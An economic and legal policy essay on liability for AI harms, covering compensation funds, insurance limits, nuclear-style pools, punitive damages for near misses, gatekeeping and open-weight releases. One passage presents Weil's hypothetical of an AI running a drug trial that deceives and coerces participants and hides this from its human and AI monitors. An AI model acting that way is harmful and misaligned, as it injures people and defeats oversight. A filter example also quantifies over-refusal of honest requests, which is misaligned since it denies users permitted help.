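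A compensation fund can pay victims without deciding who was at fault. The American vaccine fund gets its money from a tax on every dose. About 60% of its awards come from settlements in which the government does not conclude that the vaccine caused the injury. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law (2026)* reports considerable scholarly support for no-fault compensation where AI makes causation hard to prove, but much less for making the state pay for all of it. *The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around (2019)* proposed separate funds for different sectors, paid for by the AI industry. Under this proposal, anyone who accepted an award would give up the right to sue.

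A fund pays more victims faster, but it can weaken deterrence. If every developer contributes 1% of its revenue, one that halves its accidents still pays the same. Charging each developer for the accidents its own models cause would fix this, but it requires proving whose model caused each accident, which the fund was meant to avoid. Charging according to independent safety tests is more practical, as long as the tests predict real accidents. A levy on revenue would also charge nothing to someone who gives a model away, which protects open development but makes the customers of paid services cover accidents caused by free models.

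### Is the user easier to blame?

For a victim, suing the user looks simpler than tracing a fault through someone else's training data. The prompt has an identifiable author and date, and under strict user liability the victim would only have to show that the user's system caused the harm. The user, who at least knows how they set up the system, would then have to find out what went wrong further up the supply chain. Under negligence, much of this advantage disappears because the victim must still prove that a careful user would have acted differently.

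The last visible person also does not automatically attract the most blame, because people seem to care a good deal about who chose the harmful method. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) asked people in Britain and the United States to rate causes from 0 to 100. When a user told an AI to make money and the AI chose to hack bank accounts, 50 participants gave the AI an average of 80 and the user 42. In a second experiment, participants who read that the user had ordered the hacking gave the user 82 and the AI 62, even though the AI still carried it out.

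In another version, the participants also learned about a developer that had skipped its security tests or ignored their results. They rated the developer as a major cause and lowered their ratings of the user, especially when the user had asked only for money. Carro and Lagnado found no similar drop in the ratings of the AI. These ratings were opinions about short stories that spelled out what everyone had done, not verdicts, but they suggest that a user looks more responsible when nobody mentions the developer.

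Under user liability, courts would tend to overlook the developer's role. If one model misreads wind speeds and 200 farms damage their neighbours' crops as a result, the courts may see 200 separate cases of careless farming. An insurer that covers many of those farms could notice the pattern and try to recover its payouts from the developer. But an insurer that sues in a customer's place is usually bound by the customer's contract, and if that contract caps the developer's liability at a year's fees, the investigation may cost more than the insurer could recover.

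## Catastrophes too large to pay for or insure

Making developers liable usually gives victims a defendant with billions of dollars instead of one with thousands. Billions are enough to cover almost every accident. But a harm can exceed even a developer's assets, and then Shavell's point that people ignore losses they could never pay applies to the developer too.

### When the developer cannot pay either

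Imagine a model with a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $500 billion of harm. Its developer has $50 billion in assets and could take a precaution that cuts the chance to 1 in 10,000.

| | Society | Developer under strict liability |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss without the precaution | $500 million | $50 million |
| Expected loss with it | $50 million | $5 million |
| Most the precaution is worth | $450 million | $45 million |

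The precaution cuts the probability by 0.0009, which is worth $450 million to society but only $45 million to the developer. A self-interested developer will skip the precaution if it costs between those two figures. (Under negligence the lower figure would be $50 million.) The developer would have a reason to spend $300 million on the precaution only if it had about $333 billion to lose.

Developer liability still does far more here than user liability, since the user with $200,000 would again spend at most $180.

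Some developers have more than $50 billion. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reports that Anthropic has $131 billion on hand, which would make the precaution worth about $118 million to it. But Anthropic has also committed to buying roughly $800 billion of computing, and if a developer went bankrupt, victims would generally have to share what was left with suppliers and other creditors. Much of an AI company's value also depends on future sales, which might disappear in the same disaster that produced the claims.

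The ARCH Act would make developers strictly liable for catastrophes, but it does not ensure that they could pay for the damage. The Future of Life Institute warns that a single failure could do more damage than any insurer can absorb, but its summary of the bill lists no requirement that developers carry insurance or hold a minimum amount of assets.

Some harms would leave nobody alive to sue and no court to hear the case. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's S-1, the document a company files with American regulators before selling shares to the public, mentions "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Companies list risks in such filings partly to protect themselves against shareholders' lawsuits, so the phrase is weak evidence of how likely Anthropic thinks such a catastrophe is. If a model did cause human extinction, its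 developer would pay no damages, however strict the law and however rich the company, so liability alone gives developers no financial reason to prevent it.

### Why insurers hesitate

Insurance could close the gap if an insurer were able to cover the whole $500 billion. The insurer would charge about $450 million less for a model with the precaution, so the developer would have the right incentive before anything went wrong. But AI risks are hard to insure, and catastrophic ones are the hardest.

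Insurers normally set prices from past claims, and AI changes too fast for that. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, note that the length of the tasks agents can complete alone has been doubling roughly every four months, so a year-old claims record describes much weaker systems. They report that incidents roughly doubled each year from 2023 to 2025 while usage grew about 350% a year. Incidents per unit of use therefore fell by about 80%, though they caution that the data are noisy. But the worst incidents became more serious, progressing from an invented refund policy to lawsuits over deaths. An insurer that looked only at the falling rate could charge far too little.

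Insurers can sometimes price a risk despite a short record. By the 1970s, they priced nuclear accidents surprisingly well with very little data. Losses that arrive together are harder to insure. If an insurer sells 1,000 policies, each with a 1% chance of a $1 million claim each year, it should expect to pay $10 million a year. If the claims are independent, $20 million will cover them in more than 99 years out of 100. But if all the customers use the same model, and a flaw in it would hit them all at once, the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the other.

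The average loss is the same, but the insurer now needs to have $1 billion available. If investors want an extra 5% a year for putting that money at risk, the price of a policy rises from a little over $10,000 to about $60,000. This is a realistic worry because three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of business deployments, according to Trout and colleagues.

The largest losses could also exceed insurers' capital. Trout and colleagues expect private insurers to offer limited cover for AI catastrophes below $50 billion and virtually none above that. For comparison, they put American losses from the 2024 CrowdStrike outage, when a faulty security update crashed computers around the world, at tens of billions of dollars, and losses from the September 11 attacks at about $150 billion.

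Even $50 billion of insurance on top of the developer's own $50 billion would raise the value of the precaution to only $90 million, a fifth of what it is worth to society.

### The market in 2025 and 2026

Most AI risk still falls under policies that insurers wrote without considering AI. According to Trout and colleagues, more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was of this "silent" kind in March 2026. Insurers have been removing this exposure. From January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, offered them clauses that exclude generative AI from general business liability policies. The definition of generative AI covers any machine-learning system that can create text, images, audio, video or code, including simple chatbots and autonomous agents. W. R. Berkley, Cincinnati Financial and other insurers have filed exclusions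 of their own, and American regulators have approved more than 80% of such forms.

Lucas (2026), in *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI*, reports that exclusions are spreading through professional liability policies too, and that most clients have not checked their cover. Erin Kenneally, whose company sells evidence on AI risk to insurers, said in an interview that insurers are excluding AI from policies faster than they are adding cover for it (Hinton, 2026, *AI Exclusions Are Spreading*). Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, wants government policy to help build a proper market for AI insurance.

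A few specialists sell AI policies with limits of up to $50 million, covering losses such as false output, leaked data and copyright infringement. Trout and colleagues think insurers could offer billions of dollars in cover by 2030 if they share data and agree on standards. Trout works for AIUC, the start-up that sells audits and insurance for AI agents, so he has an interest in that market growing.

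They also recommend that policies for deployers exclude losses caused by failures of the underlying model, because one such failure could hit thousands of customers. But a court might make a clinic pay for a flaw that only the developer could have fixed, and the clinic's AI policy would not cover the loss. The insurer and the clinic might also spend years arguing over whether the model or the clinic's settings caused the loss, which is often impossible to tell without good records.

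Developers face a similar shortage on a larger scale. Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, reports that Anthropic's insurance did not fully cover its $1.5 billion copyright settlement. That settlement was 30 times the largest AI policy on the market, even though it was not a catastrophe. Anthropic also discloses uncapped indemnities in the filing, which add to other companies' potential claims on its assets. It warns that the whole insurance industry may lack the capacity or expertise to cover a severe AI incident, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026).

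### The nuclear precedent

Nuclear power raised the same problem in the 1950s. Electricity companies would not invest in reactors until there was a limit on what an accident could cost them, and no insurer could cover the worst case. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) calls nuclear power the most direct parallel to frontier AI, but says the sources and likelihood of an AI catastrophe are less clear.

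The United States responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which now provides two layers of coverage. The operator of a large reactor must buy about $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of all the country's reactors contribute to a shared pool. Trout and colleagues put the pool at roughly $13 billion, though the exact figure changes with inflation and the number of reactors. The act caps liability at the sum of the two layers. Any loss above the cap falls on the public, and Congress decides how to compensate victims.

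The sums are smaller in Europe. According to *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, the system built around the Paris Convention provides at least €700 million from private insurance, €500 million from the country concerned and €300 million from the member states together.

International nuclear liability treaties "channel" liability, which means that victims can claim only from the plant's operator, even if the company that supplied the reactor made the mistake. American law gets a similar result because the operator's insurance covers whoever turns out to be liable. Channelling spares victims a dispute over who caused the accident, and each plant needs one large policy instead of one for every supplier.

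The operator has no obvious counterpart among AI companies. A developer that runs its own model on its own servers is both supplier and operator. If a hospital runs an open-weight model on its own machines, the hospital looks like the operator and the developer looks like a supplier, which the treaties protect from liability. A decentralist might welcome making the hospital liable, but the treaties made operators liable partly because they are few, licensed and insured. People who run downloaded models at home are none of these.

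In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout (2024) proposes making developers strictly and exclusively liable for uninsurable risks because he considers developers the least-cost avoiders. This fits the purpose of channelling liability better than copying the roles in nuclear liability law would. But like the ARCH Act, it weakens deployers' incentive to take care. A sensible version would at least let the developer recover money from a deployer that had switched off the developer's safeguards.

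The cap weakens the incentive to take precautions. A pool of $13 billion with $500 million of insurance covers less than 3% of a $500 billion loss. If AI developers faced the same cap, the precaution in the example would be worth about $12 million to the industry as a whole, compared with $45 million to a single developer without a cap. A developer sharing the pool equally with four others would save only about $2.3 million, because the other four would pay most of the capped amount even if its carelessness caused the loss.

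The pool also works better for reactors because there are more than 90 of them, so it can raise $13 billion by charging roughly $140 million for each. Five AI developers would have to pay $2.6 billion each to raise the same amount, or $100 billion each to cover the whole $500 billion.

A pool gives its members a reason to watch one another. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American nuclear operators set up a body to inspect each other's plants, and a mutual insurer owned by the operators rewarded good results with lower premiums. Serious incidents then fell sharply. Trout and colleagues suggest a similar mutual for frontier AI developers. The nuclear record supports the idea, but government regulation also became stricter in the 1970s, so the fall in incidents cannot be attributed to the insurers alone.

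Weil rejects the comparison with nuclear power in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024). He argues that a cap on liability does less damage there because regulators know how to make a nuclear plant safe. Nobody yet knows how to make advanced AI safe, so it is more important that its developers bear the risk of a catastrophe. He thinks Price-Anderson makes sense only if the aim is to compensate victims. He is right about the cap, as the figures above show, but even without one, a developer could lose no more than it owns.

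### Punitive damages for near misses

Weil's own solution is to collect the money before a catastrophe happens. Courts would add punitive damages, meaning damages beyond compensation, when a smaller accident (often called a warning shot) shows that a developer has been taking an uninsurable risk.

In his example, an AI system running a drug trial struggles to recruit people honestly. It deceives and coerces them into joining, and hides this from the humans and the AI monitor supervising it. The drug injures 100 participants, each of whom suffers $100,000 of harm, or $10 million in total. The court also finds that deploying this system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion on average. The expected cost of that risk was

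$$0.002 \times \$1 \text{ trillion} = \$2 \text{ billion}.$$

Each participant would therefore receive $20 million in punitive damages as well as the $100,000. A developer can pay $2 billion but could never pay $1 trillion.

American courts normally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, which a victim could rarely prove after an AI accident. Very large awards may also deny defendants due process. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the U.S. Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of more than nine times the compensation would be constitutional. Weil's proposed award of $2 billion is 200 times the compensation, and a nine-to-one limit would cut it to $90 million. He answers that state courts or legislatures could drop the malice requirement and that some precedents allow high multiples, but a legislature cannot override a constitutional limit on the size of awards.

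Trout also expects courts' estimates of catastrophic risk to be erratic, and thinks developers might find good lawyers a safer investment than safety research. Weil replies that any policy for reducing AI risk, including a regulator's, depends on such an estimate. A jury at least makes its estimate after a particular system has failed in a particular way. This is a fair answer to the objection that courts would have to guess, although a jury, unlike a regulator, cannot correct a bad guess the following year.

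**How often warning shots occur.** Paying $2 billion after an accident makes a developer take the full risk into account only if the accident is certain to happen. If one dangerous system in ten causes such an accident, the developer pays $200 million on average for a $2 billion risk. A court could correct for this by awarding $20 billion. But if only one system in 50 causes such an accident, the right award is $100 billion, and the developer with $50 billion is judgment-proof again. The method works fully for that developer only if at least one dangerous system in 25 causes such an accident.

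Weil accepts that his proposal fails if warning shots are unlikely. In the discussion of *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, he also agrees that developers might prevent the warning shots without doing much about the catastrophe. For example, a developer could train its model never to deceive participants in drug trials but leave it just as willing to deceive people elsewhere. He wants the damages formula to give heavy weight to the correlation between the two risks, so that fixing the small problem pays only when it also reduces the large one. Courts would find that correlation very hard to measure.

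His simpler proposal, which does not depend on warning shots, would legally require developers to hold liability insurance in amounts that rise with a model's dangerous capabilities. A developer that could find neither an insurer nor enough capital of its own could not deploy the model. He still combined this requirement with strict liability and punitive damages in a talk that Harvard (2026) announced for February. Because policies are limited to $50 million, even a $10 billion requirement would at present allow only developers rich enough to cover themselves to deploy.

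### The government as last insurer

In practice, governments already support victims and rescue essential industries after catastrophes, because they cannot credibly promise not to. A company that expects a rescue takes less care. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* argues that this problem can arise in AI only if the disaster is large enough to force an emergency response and the industry is important enough to save. It finds that AI clearly meets the first condition.

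Trout proposes that the government charge for this protection in advance. Every developer training a model above some threshold would have to join and pay a fee for each training run based on its risk. In the $500 billion example, an accurate fee would be $500 million without the precaution and $50 million with it. Taking the precaution would save the developer $450 million, exactly what the precaution is worth to society. The developer's limited wealth would no longer matter much, because the developer would have to pay $500 million now instead of $500 billion later.

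The same reasoning applies to human extinction. Trout accepts that a government could not pay claims afterward, but it could still price the risk and collect the fee beforehand. The scheme would then work as a tax rather than as insurance.

The scheme depends on setting the right price. The government used to charge nuclear plants a fixed rate multiplied by their maximum power output, so once a plant was built, taking more care did not lower its fee. Trout would set the AI fee by surveying experts, including the developers, with a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each expert estimates a risk and predicts how the others will answer. Experts earn more for answers that turn out to be more common than predicted. In theory, this makes honesty the best strategy for anyone who expects most of the others to be honest.

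Developers would still want to understate the risk. Trout suggests ignoring a developer's own answers when setting its fee, but the developer might then exaggerate its rivals' risks to raise their fees. He would survey more independent experts than developers and fine anyone who colluded. He also recommends basing the fee on the computing power used in training, adjusted for more efficient methods. Unless the survey also covers each developer's safeguards, this repeats the nuclear mistake, because a developer could lower its fee by training a smaller model but not by making a large one safer.

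The fees would help pay for safety research through quadratic funding, a system that Buterin helped design. It gives the most public money to projects with many separate backers. If four developers each give a project $250,000, the government adds $3 million, but it adds nothing if one developer gives the whole $1 million.

Weil doubts that a tax on AI risk could work. He argues that a ton of carbon dioxide does about the same damage whoever emits it, whereas nobody can easily say how much one decision by an AI laboratory adds to the risk. Trout's survey is an attempt to solve that problem, but nobody has used the method for anything like this. If the experts put the risk at a tenth of its true size, the precaution would again be worth only $45 million to the developer.

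Trout and colleagues prefer a backstop like the one in Price-Anderson, in which private insurers and the industry pay first and the government covers the rest. In return, the government could require better security and more transparency. After the September 11 attacks, insurers withdrew terrorism coverage so suddenly that airlines could not fly and major construction stopped until the government stepped in. Agreeing on a backstop beforehand could prevent a similar shutdown after an AI disaster. But the American terrorism programme that followed is a plain subsidy, and Trout and colleagues cite evidence that it made companies less careful.

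| Proposal | Users | Deployers | Developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear-style pool, channelled to developers | Owe victims nothing | Owe victims nothing | Buy insurance and share each other's losses up to a cap |
| Weil | Remain liable under ordinary law | May share the punitive damages | Pay after near misses and hold insurance before deployment |
| Trout's indemnity | Owe nothing for uninsurable risks | Owe nothing for uninsurable risks | Pay a fee before each large training run |

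All three proposals put most of the cost on developers. User liability adds almost nothing at this scale, except against a user who sets out to cause a catastrophe, and criminal law already covers that person.

### Where rules have to come before harm

Direct safety rules, like Weil's insurance requirement and Trout's fee, apply before anyone is hurt, when the developer is still solvent and the courts still work. Suppose a version of the precaution costs $300 million. Liability gives the developer with $50 billion a reason to spend only $45 million on it, so the expected penalty for omitting it has to be at least $255 million. If inspectors would catch nine omissions in ten, a fine of $300 million is enough, and the developer can easily pay it.

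Rules can require only the precautions that a regulator knows about. Weil objects that government agencies understand frontier models less well than the laboratories do, and that no set of rules could guarantee safety except a worldwide ban on models above some level of capability. These are good reasons not to rely on rules alone, but not to leave out precautions whose value is already clear, such as protecting a dangerous model from theft or testing whether it can help someone build a biological weapon.

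Weil himself identifies several limits of liability. If a model published by Meta helped Chinese laboratories catch up, and this pushed OpenAI to hurry and led to an accident, a court could not sensibly make Meta pay. He thinks this may justify regulating open releases directly. A private laboratory may be unable to keep out another country's hackers, however much liability it faces, so it may need the government's help as well as regulation. Court judgments also can't be enforced abroad unless countries such as the United States and China agree to enforce each other's.

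Buterin would add his emergency cut in computing power only if liability proved too weak. But if a catastrophe gave no warning and left nobody able to pay, no court case would show that liability had been too weak. He would have to decide on the cut, or some other rule, in advance and without that evidence.

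## Which liability rule leads to central gatekeeping?

The main liability proposals for catastrophic harm put most of the cost on developers, and Buterin expects such costs to turn developers into gatekeepers. In *d/acc* he writes that liability close to the point of use carries the smallest risk of gatekeeping, but he offers no evidence for this ranking. One way to check it is to ask, for each rule, who gains a reason to control whom, and where people who are refused access can go instead.

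### Who would control whom

A developer that is liable for all the harm its customers cause will compare the profit from each customer with the harm that customer might cause. If a customer brings in $240 a year and has a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of causing a $50 million harm, the expected liability is $500 a year, and the developer loses $260 a year on the account. The customer may get thousands of dollars of value from the model, but the developer doesn't receive it.

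The developer could charge $260 more, which this customer might well pay. But it would have to charge everybody more or find out which customers are risky. It therefore has a reason to ask customers who they are, record what they do, and refuse those from countries or professions where checking is expensive. It also has a reason to keep its weights private, because it cannot charge for or monitor a copy on somebody else's computer. a16z expects developers to respond by severely limiting the features they offer and who may use them.

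Small developers also have to spread liability costs over fewer users. A $5 million annual bill for lawyers and insurance comes to 5 cents a user for a company with 100 million users and $50 a user for one with 100,000. If the smaller company closes, many of its customers will move to the larger one.

This sequence is plausible under strict liability, but under negligence a careful developer doesn't need to turn the $240 customer away. The danger is that courts might decide reasonable care includes identity checks.

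Deployers would police their customers for the same reasons, but there are thousands of deployers, and a clinic that one scheduling service refuses can try another. Deployer liability could still centralise power. A deployer that fears lawsuits will prefer a model from a developer rich enough to share the damages, so a small developer could lose business even if nobody can sue it. And if lawmakers define "deployer" broadly enough to include cloud companies and websites that host models, a handful of companies will have a reason to screen everyone else's models.

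A user who is liable for AI harms can't stop strangers from using AI, but a liable business can restrict its own staff. It may log their prompts and ban tools that its insurer hasn't approved. A $200,000 audit of a model costs the insurer 2 cents per user if the model has 10 million users and $200 per user if it has 1,000, so the insurer will tend to approve popular models. People without insurance or savings may stop using AI for anything risky, which is a serious drawback for a programme described as democratic.

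| Who is liable | Who gains a reason to control others | Whom they would control | Where people they refuse can go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | The developer | Everyone who uses its model | A rival's model, or an open one if any remain |
| Deployer | Many businesses, and perhaps a few hosting companies | Their customers | Another deployer |
| User | Employers and insurers | Staff and policyholders | An unapproved tool, at their own risk |

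Buterin's ranking therefore looks right, but only while insurance is voluntary. Some proposals would make every user buy insurance, to deal with users who couldn't pay damages themselves. Insurers would then decide which models people could legally run by choosing which ones to cover. If there were only two or three insurers, that would be central gatekeeping too.

### When a gatekeeper is worth having

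The legal scholar Reinier Kraakman worked out when the law should make one party answer for another's wrongdoing. Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, defined gatekeeper liability as liability for private parties who can disrupt misconduct by refusing to cooperate with the wrongdoer. An accountant who will not sign off a fraudulent company's books is an example. Zittrain (2006), in *A History of Online Gatekeeping*, sets out Kraakman's four conditions and applies them to the internet:

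- Penalties that the state can realistically impose do not deter a serious wrong.
- The gatekeepers have too little reason of their own to prevent it.
- They can and will prevent it reliably, whatever the wrongdoers want and whatever alternatives the market offers them.
- Legal rules can get them to detect it at reasonable cost.

Kraakman also counted the cost to innocent people who deal with the gatekeeper.

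Attackers whom the police cannot find meet the first condition. The second often holds too, because a developer's customers may never meet the people an attacker harms. Spier and Van Loo (2025), in *Foundations For Platform Liability*, make the same point about online platforms and add that some platforms profit from bad actors' activity. The third condition holds least well for AI, because a blocked attacker can switch to an open-weight model if one is nearly as good.

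The fourth depends on how well the gatekeeper knows its customers. Kraakman distinguished "bouncers", who turn people away on simple grounds, from "chaperones", who know their clients well enough to supervise them. A company that sells diagnostic software to 40 hospitals could be a chaperone, but a developer with 100 million accounts will mostly be a bouncer and will therefore make more mistakes.

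A hypothetical developer receives 10 million requests a day for help with computer security, of which 1,000 are malicious. Each malicious request causes $5,000 of harm on average. A filter would stop 900 of them, but it would wrongly refuse 2% of the honest ones, or about 200,000. Each wrongful refusal costs the customer $30 in wasted time and the developer 10 cents in lost revenue.

| Effect of the filter | Amount per day |
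|---|---|
| Harm prevented | $4.5 million |
| Cost to honest customers | $6 million |
| Cost to the developer | $20,000 |

A strictly liable developer installs the filter because spending $20,000 on it avoids $4.5 million in damages. But the filter also wrongly refuses honest customers, and once their lost time is counted, it leaves everyone together about $1.5 million a day worse off. Under negligence, a court that counted that time would not find the developer careless for leaving the filter out. If engineers could halve the wrongful refusals, the filter would be worth having, and the developer would install it under either rule.

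*The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2017) argues that gatekeeper liability is justified only if, combined with liability for the wrongdoers themselves, it deters them at lower cost than other rules would. For AI, this depends on what developer liability adds when users are already liable. It adds very little when a careless but solvent company misuses a model, and much more when the user is a thief with no assets.

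### What websites and banks did

Zittrain describes two rules that American courts applied to online services in the 1990s. In 1991 a court held that CompuServe was not liable for a defamatory newsletter because it saw the company as a passive distributor, like a bookseller. In 1995 another court treated CompuServe's rival Prodigy as a publisher, which is much easier to sue, because Prodigy screened its users' messages. The second court acknowledged that Prodigy might respond by screening less.

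Buterin's "tax" on control carries the same risk. For websites, Congress removed the problem in 1996 with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which generally stops people from suing a website over what its users post. The digital rights group CDT (2012) later defended this kind of protection by arguing, much as Buterin does, that users should be responsible for their own unlawful acts and that intermediaries generally should not have to police them.

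The Allow States and Victims to Fight Online Sex Trafficking Act (FOSTA), which became law in April 2018, made an exception by exposing websites to more claims over sex trafficking. It also created a new federal crime. Craigslist, a classified ads site, closed its personal ads within days of the bill passing Congress.

GAO's *Sex Trafficking*, a report by Congress's audit office, found that prosecutors had brought only one case under the new criminal provision by March 2021 and that victims had received no restitution. One person had sought damages under the same provision, and a court dismissed the claim. *FOSTA in Legal Context* (2021) concludes that the law's practical effects were much larger than its legal ones. If AI developers behave like these websites, counting lawsuits will badly underestimate a liability rule's effect, since most of the change happens before anyone sues.

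The evidence on who gained or lost is less clear. According to Brookings' *The politics of Section 230 reform*, studies suggest that FOSTA put sex workers in more danger by closing the sites they used, and it may have made trafficking harder to investigate. But federal authorities seized Backpage, the largest site in the market, the same month FOSTA became law. GAO reports that the two events together led many platform owners to move abroad, so it is hard to say how much of that move FOSTA caused. Goldman, in *So Many Unanswered Empirical Questions About FOSTA*, highlights a systematic review that leaves open whether online trafficking fell or moved elsewhere.

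This market became more fragmented, according to OCCRP's *Online Sex Trafficking Market Has Evolved Since 2018, GAO Report Reveals* (2021), and a few large gatekeepers did not take it over. FOSTA is therefore rather poor evidence that liability concentrates an industry, though it is good evidence that companies drop lawful customers when they fear liability.

Buterin's own example is bank accounts. Banks must look for money laundering among their customers and face large penalties if they miss it. An account that earns a bank $200 a year but carries a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of a $10 million penalty loses the bank $800 a year on average. Many banks have responded by closing the accounts of whole categories of customer, such as money-transfer firms and charities that work in war zones, even though nearly all of these customers are honest. The banks often give no reason, partly because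 the law forbids them to reveal that they have reported someone.

Banks are an imperfect comparison for AI developers, because regulators can fine a bank without showing that a particular victim lost money, whereas a victim suing a developer must prove a loss and its cause. The comparison fits best when AI rules require checks in advance or impose strict liability backed by large penalties.

There is also evidence that liability can encourage new technology. Spier and Van Loo cite research by Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo on medical devices, which found that high liability created more demand for new devices, on average, than it destroyed. That supports Buterin's prediction that users who fear lawsuits will buy safer tools. Spier and Van Loo conclude that chilling effects justify choosing the standard of liability and the level of damages carefully, but do not justify immunity.

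### When a rule for small companies helps the large one

A decentralist might expect a rule that spares developers to have no effect on how strong they are. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, found otherwise in a mathematical model of two companies. A developer builds a general-purpose model with safety level *β₀*. An adapter, which corresponds to a deployer that fine-tunes the model for one industry, then raises the level to *β₁*. Buyers pay *r* for each unit of final safety, and the developer receives a share *δ* of the revenue. Their profits are

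$$U_G=\delta r\beta_1-c_0\beta_0^2, \qquad U_D=(1-\delta)r\beta_1-c_1(\beta_1-\beta_0)^2,$$

where *G* is the developer, *D* is the adapter, and *c₀* and *c₁* determine how expensive safety is for each.

In the simplest case, *r*, *c₀* and *c₁* are all 1 and the companies split the revenue equally. With no rule, each contributes 0.25 units of safety, for a total of 0.5. Suppose a regulator requires only the adapter to reach 0.49. The developer can see that the adapter must do whatever work is left or abandon the product. If the developer does nothing, the adapter spends 0.2401 on safety and receives 0.245, which is barely enough to keep it in business. The developer also receives 0.245 without spending anything, so it stops working on safety.

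| Rule | Developer's contribution | Final safety | Developer's profit | Adapter's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| Adapter must reach 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.2450 | 0.0049 |
| Developer must reach 0.5 and adapter 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.2500 | 0.2500 |

The weak rule makes the product slightly less safe and wipes out nearly all the adapter's profit. The developer gains less than a third of what the adapter loses, so the two companies' joint profit falls. When they bargain over the revenue split to maximise their joint profit, the developer gets about 88% of the revenue and the adapter makes no profit.

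Safety rules work much better when they cover both the developer and the adapter. Each company would like to promise more safety work, but once the developer has done its part, the adapter earns more by cutting back. A legal minimum for both makes their promises credible, so safety doubles and both companies' profits rise.

Laufer and colleagues prove that in every game of this form where both companies get part of the revenue, some weak rule for the adapter reduces safety. Only a weak rule can have this effect. In the example, a minimum below 0.375 changes nothing because the developer still earns more by contributing. A minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 reduces safety, but one of 0.5 or more cannot.

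The result depends on the developer moving first and correctly predicting the adapter's response, and on buyers paying for safety even without regulation. Most importantly, it depends on a unit of safety from the adapter being a perfect substitute for one from the developer, which is doubtful for AI. A pool company can fit a switch that stops two pumps from running together, but it can't make up for a developer that never trained its model to refuse requests for help making nerve agents.

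The model is also about minimum standards, which some liability rules resemble more than others. Negligence liability for deployers works much like a minimum standard, because a deployer that meets the court's standard owes nothing. If that standard is slightly below the safety that the developer and deployer already achieve together, the developer could leave more of the safety work to the deployer. Under strict liability, the deployer pays for the remaining harm even if it meets that standard, so it would keep paying extra for a safer AI model.

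There are still good reasons to aim rules at the point of use. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, argue that a model which can write children's stories and draft legal documents has no single set of risks. A rule for the model itself would therefore have to rely mostly on technical features such as computing power, which are poor proxies for harm. They recommend rules that target uses but cover everyone in the chain that leads to a harm. Laufer and colleagues give an economic reason to cover the whole chain, since a rule that falls only on small companies adapting a model can strengthen the company they depend on.

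### Open weights at the end of 2026

Whether liability closes a model depends on how much its developer gains from opening it. Qiu, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation*, model a developer that can choose any degree of openness from 0 to 1. A regulator imposes a cost *p* on models less open than a threshold *θ*. The developer meets the threshold only if

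$$p \geq \theta\left(\delta+\frac{\alpha_0}{\alpha_1}-\epsilon-c\right)\alpha_1.$$

Here *α₀* is the model's performance at release, *α₁* is its performance after adaptation and, as before, *δ* is the developer's share of the revenue. The gain in reputation from openness is *ε*, and *c* is the cost of hosting a closed model. The developer opens its model if the regulatory cost it avoids, plus its gain in reputation and its savings on hosting, is at least as large as the sales it gives up plus the expense of releasing the model safely.

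Liability for released weights would add to the cost of opening a model. If opening a model has a net cost of $40 million but saves the developer $50 million in regulatory costs, the developer opens it. An extra $15 million of expected liability would reverse that decision. A law that exempts open models from paperwork, as the EU's AI Act partly does, can therefore fail to encourage developers to open their models if another law makes them riskier to publish.

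Qiu and colleagues also find that developers prefer to keep their models closed as they improve, because a strong model earns plenty without outside help. This fits Buterin's guess that the most powerful models will be closed anyway. Liability would then matter most to companies just behind the leaders, which are the main source of good open models.

More openness is not always better for small companies, either. According to Qiu and colleagues' summary, *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) finds that partial openness can lead early adapters to hold back improvements so that later rivals cannot benefit from them. This can leave everyone worse off than a closed model would.

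Moonshot, a Chinese company, is one of the developers with the most at stake. It has published the full weights of Kimi K3 under its own licence, which does not bind people the model harms. The ARCH Act's clause on released weights would hold a large developer liable for five years. The table uses invented figures, including the developers' assets, to illustrate what that might do. In this example, publishing a model is worth $30 million to its developer and adds a 0.2% chance each year of a $10 billion catastrophe.

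| Developer | Most it can lose | Share of that loss victims can expect to collect | Expected liability over five years | Publishes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American, with large assets | $10 billion | 100% | $100 million | No |
| Chinese, fully within reach of the courts | $5 billion | 100% | $50 million | No |
| Chinese, mostly out of reach | $5 billion | 10% | $5 million | Yes |

The rule would stop rich American developers from releasing open models and leave foreign developers almost unaffected. People would still have open models, but more of them would come from companies that American victims couldn't sue. The five-year limit probably wouldn't help American developers much, because newer models replace old ones quickly and most of the risk is likely to come in the first year or two.

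American courts can reach some foreign developers, because a company that sells to American customers may have a subsidiary, a bank account or unpaid invoices in the country that a court can seize. But the risk of seizure gives a developer such as Moonshot a reason to stop selling its hosted service, which it can monitor, in the United States while leaving its weights online for anyone to download. Americans could still use the model, but the company couldn't monitor how they used it.

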